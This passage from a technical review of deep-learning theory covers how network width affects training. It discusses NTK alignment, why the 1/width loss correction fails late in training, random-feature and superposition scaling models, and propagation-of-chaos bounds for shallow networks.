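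The symmetry of this task makes the result harder to interpret. Neither the inputs nor the Gaussian initial weights have a preferred direction, so at every width the exact average of the NTK over initializations depends only on the angle between two inputs. All such kernels share the same eigenfunctions, the spherical harmonics, and the quadratic target consists of harmonics of a single degree, which have a common eigenvalue. In an unlimited ensemble, changing the width therefore could not change how the target is distributed across modes. The measured differences in C(k) most likely come from averaging a limited number of kernels or from evaluating them on a limited number of inputs. Any delay left in an unlimited ensemble would have to come from the eigenvalues or the covariance.

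Photographs have no such symmetry, so this objection doesn't apply to the second test. Vyas and his co-authors computed the final NTK of each ResNet-18 they had trained on CIFAR-5m and averaged these kernels over the ensemble at each width. They then calculated how quickly a network whose kernel stayed fixed at this average would learn the CIFAR-5m labels under the squared error. The wider networks' kernels gave slightly faster learning. The eigenvalues were again nearly the same across widths, but C(k) differed.

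This evidence is only suggestive, because it uses frozen kernels to explain networks whose kernels changed during training. The real networks also started with different kernels and minimized the cross-entropy. Training also shapes the final kernel. Feature learning tends to align the NTK with the target, so a network that learned more slowly for some other reason could end up with a less aligned kernel. The poor alignment would then result from the slow learning rather than cause it.

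Atanasov and colleagues found that kernel regression with a network's final NTK reproduces the network's test error at widths of 177, 421 and 1,000, under both weak and strong feature learning. The final kernel therefore carries information about the function the network learned, but the spectral account has to explain how fast the network learned it.

CIFAR-5m is also the task on which the widths differed least. A more direct test would be to measure the averaged kernel at many points during training on ImageNet or Wikitext-103, where the bias is large, and use all of these measurements to predict the ensemble's loss. If the prediction were accurate, repeating it with the narrow kernels' eigenvalues but the wide kernels' eigenvectors would show how much of the delay comes from the rotation.

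## Why does the 1/width rule fail late in training?

Perturbation theory around the infinite-width limit predicts that a network's extra loss falls as 1/N, where N is the width, whatever the task. In a fit of the form loss = C·N^(−β) + D, the exponent β should therefore be 1. Vyas and colleagues fitted this formula to the training losses of their μP networks after two passes through ImageNet and one pass through Wikitext-103. The fits had an R² above 0.99, but β differed between the tasks and was clearly not 1. They concluded that perturbation theory does not describe these networks late in training.

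The value of β matters when extrapolating from small models. Suppose the last doubling of width lowered the loss by 0.02. If β = 1, each further doubling lowers the loss half as much as the one before, and all of them together lower it by another 0.02. If β = 1/2, each lowers it 71% as much as the one before, and together they lower it by 0.048.

### Noise and resolution

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes variance-limited from resolution-limited scaling. Scaling with width is variance-limited when the dataset has a fixed size and the network is more than large enough to fit it. At width N, the predictions have variance of order 1/N, and because the loss is a smooth function of the predictions, this variance shifts the average loss by the same order. The argument needs only a smooth limit, so the exponent is 1 for every architecture and dataset.

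Scaling is resolution-limited when data are practically unlimited and model size limits performance. The exponent then depends on the data. Bahri and colleagues picture the inputs as lying on a smooth surface of dimension d, which the model divides into regions, roughly one per parameter. Halving the size of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters. If the model fits a straight line or plane in each region, its error there is proportional to the square of the region's size, so the squared error is proportional to the fourth power. With m parameters, the loss therefore falls as m^(−4/d).

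At fixed depth the number of parameters grows as N², so this becomes N^(−8/d). The width exponent is 1/2 for d = 16. It happens to be 1 for d = 8, although the argument doesn't involve noise from initialization. The corresponding formula for dataset size worked well when the targets came from random networks, but its fit to standard image datasets was less clear.

Bahri and colleagues also found that merging the classes of an image task into broader ones left the exponents unchanged, while using different images or adding noise changed them strongly. If that also holds for the width exponent late in training, a "task-dependent" β depends more on the inputs than on the labels.

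Vyas and colleagues trained their networks on fresh or heavily altered data, so the losses could well be resolution-limited. But the resolution-limited account describes well-trained models and leaves out the course of training, so it can't explain why the loss curves of different widths first agree and then separate.

### A model with random features

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) solves a model that includes training time. The target is a weighted sum of many patterns, which stand for the NTK eigenfunctions of an infinitely wide network and have eigenvalues λₖ. The trained model can use only N random mixtures of these patterns, called random features, and learns one weight for each. N therefore counts random features, not neurons. The features stay fixed, as they do in lazy training.

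Let A be the matrix of mixing coefficients, with N rows and independent random entries of mean zero and variance one. Let v be the vector of errors in the modes and Λ the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. With unlimited data and small steps,

dv/dt = −GΛv, with G = AᵀA/N.

As N grows, G approaches the identity matrix and each mode decays independently as e^(−λₖt). At finite N, the off-diagonal entries of G are random numbers of order 1/√N, and they mix the modes. G also has rank at most N, so training can change v in at most N directions. Any error outside those directions remains no matter how long training lasts.

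The simplest case has M modes with equal eigenvalues of 1. If N is much smaller than M, the rows of A are nearly orthogonal and each has a squared length of about M. G then has N eigenvalues near M/N, and the others are zero. The average share of a mode's error that remains at time t is

(1 − N/M) + (N/M) e^(−Mt/N).

The initial slope of this curve is −1 for every N, so the error falls at the same rate at first for models of different sizes. With N/M = 0.1, the error levels off at 0.9 by about t = 0.3. With N/M = 0.2, it levels off at 0.8 after twice as long. Neither plateau comes from a 1/N correction.

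If N is much larger than M, the remaining share is instead about e^(−t) cosh(t√(M/N)). To first order, this is 1 + Mt²/(2N) times the infinite-size value, the same kind of correction as for a single lazy mode in DMFT. The model therefore follows the 1/N rule when it has more features than modes to learn and plateaus when it has fewer.

### How learned modes use up the features

In a realistic task the modes have very different speeds, so the number the model is trying to learn grows during training. Bordelon and colleagues let the eigenvalues fall as λₖ = k^(−b) and the target's power in mode k fall as k^(−a). By time t, an infinitely large model has learned the modes with λₖt above 1, of which there are about t^(1/b). The loss is the power in all the later modes. If the model has learned n modes, this is roughly

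Σ_(k>n) k^(−a) ≈ n^(−(a−1))/(a − 1),

so the loss falls as t^(−(a−1)/b).

A model with N features that has learned n modes can change its N weights in only N − n directions without losing what it has learned. On average, a fraction (N − n)/N of a new mode's squared length lies in those directions, so the model learns that mode at speed λₖ(1 − n/N) instead of λₖ. The slowdown is small and proportional to 1/N while n is far below N, but as n approaches N, these directions run out and learning stops.

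Bordelon and colleagues make this exact for large systems with a response function R, which they calculate with DMFT as a function of frequency. Replacing the frequency by 1/t gives a rough version in terms of time:

R = 1 − (1/N) Σₖ λₖRt/(1 + λₖRt).

Each term of the sum is close to 1 if the model has learned the corresponding mode and close to 0 if it has not, so the sum is a smoothed count of learned modes. The equation therefore agrees with the argument about free directions. The product Rt is an effective training time, because the finite model at time t has learned about as much as an infinitely large one at time Rt.

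For b = 1.25, the value in the main simulations by Bordelon and colleagues, the sum is approximately 4.28·(Rt)^0.8. The factor of 4.28 comes mostly from slow modes that the model has learned in part. Solving the equation for two sizes gives:

| Training time t | Effective time, N = 1,000 | Effective time, N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.74 | 9.87 |
| 100 | 85 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 440 | 630 |
| 10,000 | 820 | 1,720 |
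| Unlimited | 910 | 2,180 |

At t = 10, the larger model lags behind the infinite one by 0.13 and the smaller model by 0.26. At t = 100, the lags are 8 and 15. Doubling N roughly halves the lag at both times, as the 1/N rule predicts. By t = 10,000, both models are close to the longest effective time they can reach, and the rule has failed. A series in 1/N is a series in the number of learned modes divided by N, so it stops being useful when that ratio is no longer small.

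### Doubling the size, early and late

The longest effective time grows as N^b, so a model with N features never learns more than a fixed multiple of N modes, and its loss levels off at a floor proportional to N^(−(a−1)). In simulations with a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, Bordelon and colleagues found that the loss approached its limit as 1/N early in training, while the final loss fell as N^(−0.5).

In this example, doubling N halves the early gap but only multiplies the late floor by 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. The gap switches from the first rule to the second when t^(1/b) is comparable to N, at a time proportional to N^b. Doubling N therefore makes the period of agreement 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times as long. Both results depend on the task. The floor depends on how the target's power is spread over the modes (a), and the period of agreement depends on the kernel's eigenvalues (b).

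The early gap also grows as training proceeds. The relative slowdown is of order t^0.8/N and the loss falls as t^(−0.4), so the difference in loss is of order t^0.4/N. At the crossover time N^1.25, this equals N^(−0.5), the size of the floor, so a loss curve shows no sudden break between the two regimes.

Very easy tasks are an exception. If the target's power falls fast enough with k, the modes the model never learns contribute less than the small errors left in those it has mostly learned. Bordelon and colleagues give the condition a > 2b + 1, under which the floor falls as N^(−2b). This condition accounts only for the bias. For a single model, the same equations add a variance term of order N^(−b), so the exception already begins at a > b + 1. Bordelon and colleagues consider such tasks rare in natural data.

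In this model, the 1/N rule still holds at any fixed time t for sizes well above t^(1/b), so longer training raises the size at which it starts to hold. If real networks behave similarly, those that Vyas and colleagues trained on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 were too narrow for the rule to hold after that much training.

A fitted β would then depend on the widths chosen and the time of measurement as well as the task. If the widths fall on both sides of the crossover, the fit gives a value between the early and late exponents. Extrapolating to very large widths would also overestimate the remaining gain, because a fit dominated by narrow networks misses the faster 1/N decline that begins at larger widths. In the earlier example with β = 1/2, the remaining gain would be less than the 0.048 that the fit predicts.

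This result does not depend on repeated examples. Bordelon and colleagues also solved the online case, where each example is used only once. A small batch added noise to the loss, but the plateau still depended on N, not on the batch size.

### Why more copies do not add features

The model also explains why an ensemble can perform worse than one larger model. Each member has its own N random directions, but the members tend to learn the same leading modes and miss the same slow ones, so averaging can't recover the slow modes.

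Solving the late-time equations for unlimited data gives simple expressions for both cases. Write r for the longest effective time. The final losses are

one model: Σₖ k^(−a)/(1 + λₖr)

unlimited ensemble: Σₖ k^(−a)/(1 + λₖr)².

For large N, the ratio of the second sum to the first is 1 − (a − 1)/b, which is 0.6 for a = 1.5 and b = 1.25. Initialization variance thus makes up 40% of the late floor and finite-size bias the other 60%, at every large N. The cost of a training step is proportional to the number of features, so two models with N features cost as much as one with 2N:

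| Cost per step | Several models with N features | One larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0 |

The entries are final losses relative to that of a single model with N features. A single model with 2.8N features does as well as an infinitely large ensemble of models with N features each.

Bordelon and colleagues give a more general argument that applies at any point in training. For E models with N features each, they write the loss as B + V/(NE), where B is the bias and V/N is the variance of one model. If compute per step is fixed, so is NE, and using fewer, larger models helps as long as it raises neither B nor V. The larger model also did better in their simulations at equal compute.

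The result changes when the number of training examples P is smaller than N, because the number of modes a fully trained model can learn then depends on P. The bias no longer depends on N, and an infinite ensemble matches an infinitely large model. Model size affects only the variance, which falls as 1/N, as in the variance-limited regime of Bahri and colleagues.

This may explain much of the disagreement between the ensemble experiments. The MNIST networks of Geiger and colleagues could fit all their images, while those of Vyas and colleagues kept receiving new data. The experiments also differed in length of training, so they don't show which difference mattered more.

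### From random features to trained ones

This model applies directly to a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights learn, because each neuron then supplies one random feature. In a deep network where all the weights learn, lazy training has one feature per weight, or about N² features for width N, but the variance of its kernel is still of order 1/N. Bahri and colleagues also note that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of parameters in a linear model, but only to the square root of that number in a deep network.

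The rank limit of a lazy deep network could therefore be near N² modes instead of N. A floor that falls as the inverse square root of the number of features would then fall as 1/N, and the fitted β would be 1 for a reason unrelated to perturbation theory. This is a rough estimate, because the features of a real network are not independent random mixtures. Bordelon and colleagues acknowledge that the true mixing matrix is generally unknown.

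They tested the theory on residual networks classifying CIFAR-5m images as animals or objects. In the initial NTK, the eigenvalues fell roughly as k^(−2.0), and the share of the task outside the first k modes fell as k^(−0.15). With b = 2 and a = 1.15, the model predicts that the best loss for a given amount of computation C falls as C^(−0.05). The linearized networks, whose kernels stay at their initial values, followed this prediction closely. With these exponents, doubling the number of features would lower the late floor by only 10% but quadruple the period of agreement.

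When Bordelon and colleagues trained the same kind of network normally for 64 epochs, allowing it to learn features, it did much better. The loss fell faster with computation, and its exponent differed substantially from the predicted one. Changes in the kernel help to explain this. In a network of width 128, the eigenvalue exponent dropped from 2.0 to about 1.4, with much of the drop early in training, and the top mode came to contain more and more of the task. But even the loss predicted from the final kernel fell more slowly than the observed loss. The kernel was still changing, so the right exponents could not be calculated from a single snapshot of it.

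The random-feature model doesn't learn features, which is a serious gap in the explanation because the fits by Vyas and colleagues come from μP networks, which do. The model can't fit a large part of the target because its N mixtures are fixed. If training could also change the mixtures, a single one would be enough, since it could become the target itself. The rank argument therefore doesn't apply directly to a single-output network that learns its features. The random-feature model shows how a task-dependent power can replace a 1/N correction, but it doesn't establish that this happened on ImageNet or Wikitext-103.

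### Crowded features

A language model has to represent a very large number of features, such as words and concepts, within vectors of length N, so one well-chosen direction isn't enough for its task. When there are more features than dimensions, some features have to share dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied how this sharing affects the loss in a small model. Under weak superposition, the model represents only the most frequent features, without interference between them. The loss then depends on how often the missing features occur. If the loss from feature k is proportional to k^(−a) and the model keeps the first N, the missing features contribute about N^(−(a−1)), by the same sum that gives the floor in the random-feature model.

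Under strong superposition, the model represents all the features, but their directions overlap. Liu and colleagues found that the loss is then inversely proportional to N for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because reading the value of one feature also picks up part of every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap between their directions, so the squared error depends on the squared overlaps.

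The size of these overlaps follows from a short calculation. For a random unit vector in N dimensions, the squares of its N coordinates add up to 1, so its squared overlap with any fixed direction averages 1/N. A careful arrangement can't do much better. For n unit vectors, the average squared overlap between different vectors is at least

(n − N)/(N(n − 1)),

which is close to 1/N when n is much larger than N. With 50,000 features, the minimum is 0.00098 for N = 1,000 and 0.00048 for N = 2,000, so doubling the width halves the interference.

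The 1/N from superposition has a different origin from the 1/N of perturbation theory. The perturbative rule holds in the random-feature model while the number of modes learned is far below N, whereas the superposition rule holds when the number of features represented is far above N. The perturbative correction is the difference from the infinite-width network at the same point in training, and it can start near zero and grow. Interference remains after training is complete because it comes from the limit on how much N dimensions can represent.

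Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models show strong superposition and match the predictions of their small model. They also find agreement with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula for a language model's loss in terms of its parameters and training data. These comparisons support a loss that falls roughly as 1/N, where N is width, but they don't isolate width, because models in one family usually differ in depth too. Converting the Chinchilla law from parameters to width also requires an assumption about depth, since the number of parameters grows as N² at fixed depth and as N³ if depth grows in proportion to width.

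This result seems to conflict with the exponents that Vyas and colleagues found on Wikitext-103. Their transformers had only four layers and were trained for only one pass through a fairly small dataset, so they may not have reached the point where interference dominates the loss. The difference could also come from the fitting method or the range of widths. The two studies don't provide enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

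Task-dependent exponents are no easier to interpret. In *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, Sous and Winer (2026) analysed a random-feature model whose inputs are mostly zero. Input j is nonzero with probability j^(−(α₁+1)), and its variance is j^(−(α₁+α₂+2)). When the number of features N is much smaller than the number of examples, the final loss falls as N^(−(α₁+α₂+1)). A model with dense inputs of the same variance has the same exponent, so we can't tell from how the loss scales with N whether the inputs are sparse.

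Sparsity affects how the loss scales when the number of examples P is the bottleneck. The training set contains only inputs up to about j = P^(1/(α₁+1)), so the model can't learn about rarer ones. For a variance of j^(−1.5), the loss falls as P^(−0.5) with dense inputs but only as about P^(−0.4) with sparse inputs (α₁ = 0.25). The loss falls as N^(−0.5) for both kinds of input. Sous and Winer trained their models to completion with fixed features, so they don't extend the theory to feature learning. They cite a 2025 model by Bordelon and others in which the scaling regimes depend on the difficulty of the task.

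Different mechanisms can produce the same width exponent, so more measurements of β at the end of training can't identify the cause. Measuring β repeatedly during long μP runs would be more informative. If perturbation theory applies early and a limit on learned modes dominates later, β should start near 1 and move to a task-dependent value, with the change coming later in wider networks. If superposition dominates the final loss, β should end near 1 even on tasks with different feature frequencies. Ensembles would be a less reliable test, because independently trained networks may arrange their features differently, and averaging their outputs could also remove some of the interference.

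## Is there a proof that a finite network stays close to its limit?

Proofs exist for networks with one hidden layer, but they cover either a limited period of training or targets that the infinite-width network learns quickly. The proofs use methods developed for large systems of interacting particles.

### Neurons as particles

Take the network

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ σ(wᵢ · x),

where the input x has d coordinates, σ is the activation function, and training changes only the N weight vectors wᵢ. The factor 1/N keeps feature learning at full strength. With the squared error, unlimited data and small steps, and with constants absorbed into the unit of time, each neuron follows

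dwᵢ/dt = E[(y − f(x)) σ′(wᵢ · x) x],

where E is an average over the data. A neuron is then a particle at position wᵢ in d-dimensional space and, as in DMFT, the others affect it only through the output f.

The particles start as independent random draws. They become correlated during training because their updates all depend on the same f, which contains a random error when N is finite. Propagation of chaos is the property that they nevertheless stay close to independent draws from the infinite-width distribution. "Chaos" here means statistical independence. A strong version of the property concerns the positions of the neurons, while a weak version, which is enough for predicting the loss, concerns only averages over them, such as the output.

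Proofs usually pair each neuron with an imaginary partner that starts from the same weights but moves as if the network's output were f∞, the output at infinite width. Since f∞ is not random, the partners don't affect one another and stay independent throughout training. Their average output therefore differs from f∞ by an amount of order 1/√N at any time in training. The remaining step is to bound the displacement δᵢ between each real neuron and its partner, which is zero at the start.

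### The standard bound and its time limit

A real neuron and its partner move at different velocities for three reasons: they are in different places, the other neurons have also moved away from their partners, and the partners' average output is not exactly f∞. Let δ be the largest displacement of any neuron. If the velocity is a smooth function of the positions, the first two effects together are at most Lδ for some constant L, called a Lipschitz constant. The third is at most some ε of order √(d/N), apart from logarithms. Hence

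dδ/dt ≤ Lδ + ε.

Grönwall's inequality states that δ can't exceed the solution of the corresponding equation, so

δ(t) ≤ (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

The squared gap between the outputs is of order δ² plus the partners' sampling error. Absorbing a factor of 2 into L gives the standard bound, exp(Lt) · poly(d)/N, where poly(d) is some power of d.

For any fixed t this goes to zero as 1/N, which proves that the limit exists. For a given network, however, it soon becomes useless. With L = 1 and the factor poly(d) set to 1, these are the widths at which it guarantees a squared gap of at most 0.01:

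| Training time t | Required width N |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 2.2 million |
| 20 | 49 billion |
| 50 | 5 × 10²³ |

The guarantee lasts until t = ln(N/100), so doubling the width extends it by only 0.7 units of time. Training often takes far longer than log N. If part of the target is learned at a rate of 0.01, removing 99% of the error in that part takes 460 units.

The bound assumes that every neuron spends all of training in the most unstable place possible. Estimating L more carefully at each moment helps, but according to *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025), this approach had extended such results only to times of order log d. Learning many high-dimensional targets takes time that grows as a power of d, because the neurons begin near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero.

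### Amplification, damping and sampling noise

To get further, Glasgow and her co-authors keep track of what happens to a displacement instead of bounding everything by L. To leading order, the equation for neuron i is

dδᵢ/dt = Aᵢδᵢ − E[g(x) σ′(wᵢ · x) x] + eᵢ,

where wᵢ is now the position of the partner. Their networks keep every weight vector at length 1, which adds a projection to each term.

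The matrix Aᵢ describes how the neuron's velocity changes with its own position. Aᵢ shrinks the displacement where the loss is convex in that neuron's position, but can amplify it elsewhere, such as near a saddle.

The middle term is damping. The function g is the change in the network's output that all the displacements cause together,

g(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ σ′(wⱼ · x) x · δⱼ.

If the displaced neurons make the output too large on some input, training pushes it back down. With this term alone, the mean squared displacement would change at the rate −2E[g²], so it could never increase. The last term, eᵢ, is fresh sampling noise of order 1/√N from the difference between the partners' average output and f∞.

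Errors can still grow very large despite damping. Damping spreads its correction over all the neurons, so an error that one neuron has amplified can displace another that has not yet left the saddle. The second neuron then amplifies the error again when it leaves. If each neuron multiplies an error by only 10, twenty such transfers in a row multiply it by 10²⁰.

### Targets that the polynomial bound covers

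Glasgow and colleagues exclude such chains by assuming that any one neuron's amplification up to time T is bounded by a power of d and T, and that, away from the target's own neurons, displacing one neuron affects the others by an average of at most order 1/T. They also assume that the target is itself a network with a few neurons, and that a trained neuron close to one of these is pulled towards it. Without this pull, their estimate of the displacement grows roughly as exp(√T), which is much slower than exp(T) but faster than any power of T.

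Under these and some symmetry conditions, they prove that the distance between the finite and infinite distributions of neurons up to time T is at most

poly(d, t)/√N,

with a similar term for the number of training examples. A width that grows as a power of d and T is therefore enough.

They verified all the conditions for one family of problems, single-index models, in which the target depends on the input only through its component along one direction w*. The inputs are Gaussian, and the network's activation has the same shape as the target, an even polynomial. The lowest-order term in this polynomial's Hermite expansion, a standard expansion for Gaussian inputs, has degree k of at least 4. When k is larger, the initial signal is weaker and training stays near the saddle longer. The time to reach a fixed small loss is of order d^((k−2)/2).

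A simplified calculation shows why amplification stays limited here. Let α be a neuron's overlap with w*, which starts at about 1/√d. While α is small, it follows dα/dt = α^(k−1), apart from constants, so a small displacement in α grows at the rate (k − 1)α^(k−2). Dividing one equation by the other shows that the displacement grows in proportion to α^(k−1). For k = 4 and d = 100, α rises from 0.1 to 1 in about 50 units of time, and the displacement grows by a factor of 1,000. Grönwall's inequality with the largest growth rate, 3, would allow a factor of more than 10⁶⁴. The actual factor is much smaller because the growth rate is close to 3 only when α is near 1, and α passes through that range quickly.

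The width the theorem requires is not practical either. It is at least d^(13k) neurons, which is 10¹⁰⁴ for k = 4 and d = 100. The theorem's contribution is to show that this width grows as a power of d instead of exponentially.

Simulations suggest that the true requirement is much milder. Glasgow and her co-authors compared networks of 4,096 or more neurons with much wider ones that contained the same starting neurons. In every task they tried, the squared output gap fell at least as fast as 1/N once N was large enough, and it shrank almost steadily during training. Several tasks violated the theorem's assumptions, such as the parity of four input bits and a single-index target whose shape differs from the activation. They looked for a target for which propagation of chaos fails and did not find one. They did not vary d enough to check how the required width depends on it.

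They describe a case outside their setting in which the limit is probably misleading. Suppose the weight vectors can grow without bound and the activation is homogeneous, meaning longer weights scale up a neuron's output. For k = 4 and d = 10,000, a fraction of roughly e^(−100) of random neurons start with an overlap of 0.1 or more, ten times the typical value. An infinitely wide network contains such neurons and can learn the target in a time of order 100 by growing their weights very large. A real network contains none, so it needs a time of order 10,000. The argument is heuristic, but it shows that the infinite-width limit can learn quickly only because of neurons too rare to appear at any feasible width.

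### A bound that holds for all time

The result for single-index models holds only until the loss reaches a fixed small value. In *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, Glasgow and Bruna (2026) removed the time limit for targets that the infinite-width network learns fast enough. They also dropped the requirement that the target consist of a few neurons.

When the weights are unconstrained, the amplification matrix is

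Aᵢ = E[(y − f∞(x)) σ″(wᵢ · x) x xᵀ].

It contains the remaining error of the infinite-width network as a factor. Let ℒ(t) be this network's excess loss, the part of its squared error that does not come from noise in the labels. Then the size of Aᵢ is at most C√ℒ(t), where C depends on the activation and the data. Once the limit has learned the target, there is nothing left to amplify displacements. Over the whole of training, amplification multiplies them by at most e^(CS), where

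S = ∫ √ℒ(t) dt.

If ℒ falls as t^(−c), the integral converges when c is greater than 2. The next table takes C = 1 and ℒ = (1 + t)^(−c) and gives the largest amplification this argument allows by t = 10,000:

| Exponent c | Largest amplification |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10⁸⁶ |

A finite S isn't enough to keep the neurons close to their partners, because the sampling noise keeps pushing them. The displacements may grow in proportion to t, and Glasgow and Bruna think a uniform bound on the neurons' positions may be unattainable. The output can stay close to its limit even when the neurons don't. Suppose that moving the neurons a distance X in a certain direction changes the output by 0.01X, and that the sampling error in the output is 0.01. Training then moves the neurons until X = −1, where the change in the output cancels the sampling error. The neurons have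 moved a long way, but the change in the output never exceeded the sampling error that caused it.

This reasoning ignores terms of second order in the displacements, which become important late in training. The proof bounds these terms until a time of order N^(1/6). After that, Glasgow and Bruna use the fact that gradient descent with small steps never raises the finite network's loss. Both networks are already close to the target and can't move away from it, so they stay close to each other.

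For a loss that falls as t^(−c), the squared gap at all times is then at most of order

(K · d/N)^(min(c, 6)/6),

up to logarithmic factors, where K does not depend on N. For c = 3, halving the bound takes four times the width. For c of 6 or more the bound falls as 1/N. If all one knows is that S is finite, the bound falls as (d/N)^(1/3). At exactly c = 2 the integral diverges, but so slowly that a weaker bound survives, with an exponent of 1/(3 + 5C).

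The theorem barely constrains the relative gap late in training. For example, with N = 1,000,000 and c = 3, and ignoring constants, the detailed comparison ends at t = 10, when the infinite-width loss is about 0.001. At t = 1,000 the infinite-width loss is 10⁻⁹, but the theorem would still allow the finite network's loss to be stuck near 0.001. The theorem limits how high a narrow network's loss can plateau, but it doesn't rule out a plateau.

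The constant K is also enormous. It equals exp(20C(B + c/(c − 2))), where B is the burn-in time, the time before the loss begins its power-law decline. For C = 1, B = 1 and c = 3, K is e⁸⁰, so the bound falls below 1 only at widths above 5 × 10³⁴ times d. If B is of order log d, K grows as a power of d. If B is larger, as in the single-index models with k of at least 4, the required width grows faster than any power of d.

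### Assumptions and experiments

The theorem requires a smooth activation whose derivatives do not grow too large. This excludes ReLU, though a smoothed ReLU qualifies if the network trains on the full data distribution instead of a finite sample. The inputs and labels must not have heavy tails, and the initial weights must be bounded. The weight vectors may have fixed length or move freely, but the output weights stay fixed. Glasgow and Bruna expect the result to extend to trained output weights but have not checked every detail. Their formal statement also covers a finite number of training examples and a finite step size.

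They also prove that if S is finite, some distribution of neurons must reproduce the target exactly. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to targets that the architecture can't represent even at infinite width.

They tested how often the condition on the loss holds by training networks on single-index targets of four degrees of smoothness until t = 512, using a network with 32,768 neurons to approximate the infinite-width limit. For inputs with 128 coordinates, the integral of √ℒ levelled off for every target, at higher values for the rougher ones. For inputs with two coordinates, it kept growing for the roughest target and levelled off for the others. An earlier analysis of a closely related problem gives a loss of t^(−2) for that roughest target, which is exactly the borderline for the condition. In further examples, with neurons on the surface of a three-dimensional sphere, smooth targets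 met the condition and a singular one did not, even though the network eventually learned it.

These runs test the theorem's condition but not its conclusion, because they don't compare networks of different widths. They also used ReLU, which the theorem excludes, and the single-index runs trained both layers. A finite run can't prove that an integral converges, but the runs are reasonable evidence that the condition holds for smooth synthetic targets.

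### Taking the width limit first

An earlier, similar result takes the limits in the opposite order. By the ordinary central limit theorem, the 1/√N deviation of an average from its mean is Gaussian for large N. *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks* (Chen, Rotskoff, Bruna and Vanden-Eijnden, 2020) follows the corresponding deviation of a network through training. According to Glasgow and Bruna, Chen et al. multiply the squared output gap by N, let N go to infinity, and only then let the training time grow. For a finite training set and a loss that falls as t^(−4), the time average of the rescaled gap stays bounded.

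The order matters because the first limit removes every term beyond the leading one. Suppose the squared gap were

1/N + t²/N².

If the squared gap at time t is 1/N + t²/N², then N times the squared gap is 1 + t²/N. This tends to 1 when N goes to infinity at fixed t, and it stays at 1 if t then goes to infinity. But a network of 10,000 neurons would have a squared gap of 0.0002 at t = 100 and about 1 at t = 10,000. Taking N to infinity first misses this growth, and the leading-order fluctuations from DMFT have the same limitation. A bound that is uniform in time for each finite N also has to control the t²/N² term, which is why Glasgow and Bruna need a loss that falls as t^(−6) to get the full 1/N rate.

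### Adding noise to training

Random noise in the updates offers another route to bounds that hold for all time. In mean-field Langevin dynamics, each neuron receives a small Gaussian kick at every step. The kicks gradually erase the neurons' memory of earlier errors. If old displacements fade at a rate κ, the inequality behind the standard bound becomes

dδ/dt ≤ −κδ + ε,

and δ never exceeds ε/κ. In practice the proofs apply this idea to the distribution of neurons. They obtain the rate from a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which guarantees that the distribution approaches its equilibrium exponentially fast. *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for kinetic mean field Langevin dynamics* (2023) proves such a bound for noisy training with momentum, under the assumption that the loss is convex as a function of the distribution of neurons.

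The difficulty is that κ can be very small. A neuron that has to cross a barrier of height b to reach a better position, with noise of strength τ, takes a time of order e^(b/τ) to do so. For b = 1 this is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and 485 million at τ = 0.05. Weak noise can make κ exponentially small, while strong noise makes κ large but keeps the network from settling on an accurate solution. Glasgow and colleagues point out that the exponential dependence then moves from the width to the running time. A bound that holds for all time may still be of little use if the network needs an exponentially long time to learn.

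### Losses that fall slowly

Glasgow and Bruna acknowledge that the losses on many tasks fall too slowly to meet the condition c > 2, as studies of scaling laws show. In the random-feature model of Bordelon and colleagues, only very easy tasks, those with a > 2b + 1, meet it. With a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, the infinite-width loss falls as t^(−0.4), and the integral of √ℒ reaches about 2,000 by t = 10,000. If C = 1, the proof would then allow displacements to grow by a factor of e^2000.

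We can infer that the theorem gives no guarantee for image and language tasks whose loss falls slowly, as a power law, which are the kind where experiments show narrow networks falling behind. This doesn't prove that the gap must grow, because the bound assumes every neuron undergoes the worst possible amplification at every moment, and nobody knows whether the condition on the loss is necessary. Glasgow and Bruna leave open whether the guarantee can be proved for slower losses or whether there is a counterexample.

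The triangle inequality bounds the distance between the finite and infinite-width networks' outputs by the sum of their distances from the target. So if the infinite-width network eventually learns the target, a permanent absolute gap between the outputs can remain only if the finite network's loss stops falling at some positive value. This holds regardless of how fast either network learns.

### Deeper networks

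The particle picture depends on having one hidden layer. A neuron in the second hidden layer has N incoming weights, so its position lies in a space whose dimension grows with the width. One therefore can't treat the neurons as a growing number of particles in a fixed space.

Glasgow and colleagues cite two results for multilayer networks. Pham and Nguyen (2021) proved that the fluctuations of such networks stay controlled for all time, but only in the infinite-width limit, so their result doesn't give a bound for a particular N. Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023) compared a network of polynomial width with its limit over a training time that grows as a power of d. Their proof applies to a special bottleneck architecture and a symmetric target. For deep linear residual networks, Zhang and Hayou give a bound that holds for a fixed number of training steps.

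Glasgow and Bruna suggest that their method could be extended to residual networks and transformers. Propagation of chaos has already been studied in transformers, but with the tokens of the input text as the particles, so those theorems describe what happens as the text gets longer, not as the network gets wider.

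## What changes when data are few, repeated or arrive in sequence?

The expansions in 1/N let the width N grow while the number of training examples P stays fixed. In practice, P is usually larger than N. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images, and few networks have layers of 50,000 neurons. With each additional example, the random initial weights can disturb training in another way, so the finite-width correction can be of order P/N instead of 1/N.

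### Every example adds a direction for noise

Bordelon and Pehlevan analyzed a linear network with one hidden layer and orthogonal training inputs. Because the inputs are orthogonal, the network's NTK at infinite width has no entries linking different examples. The P targets form a vector y, whose length |y| they kept fixed as P grew. Since the infinite-width kernel is the same for every example, the error vector points along y throughout training as it shrinks to zero, with no error in the other P − 1 directions.

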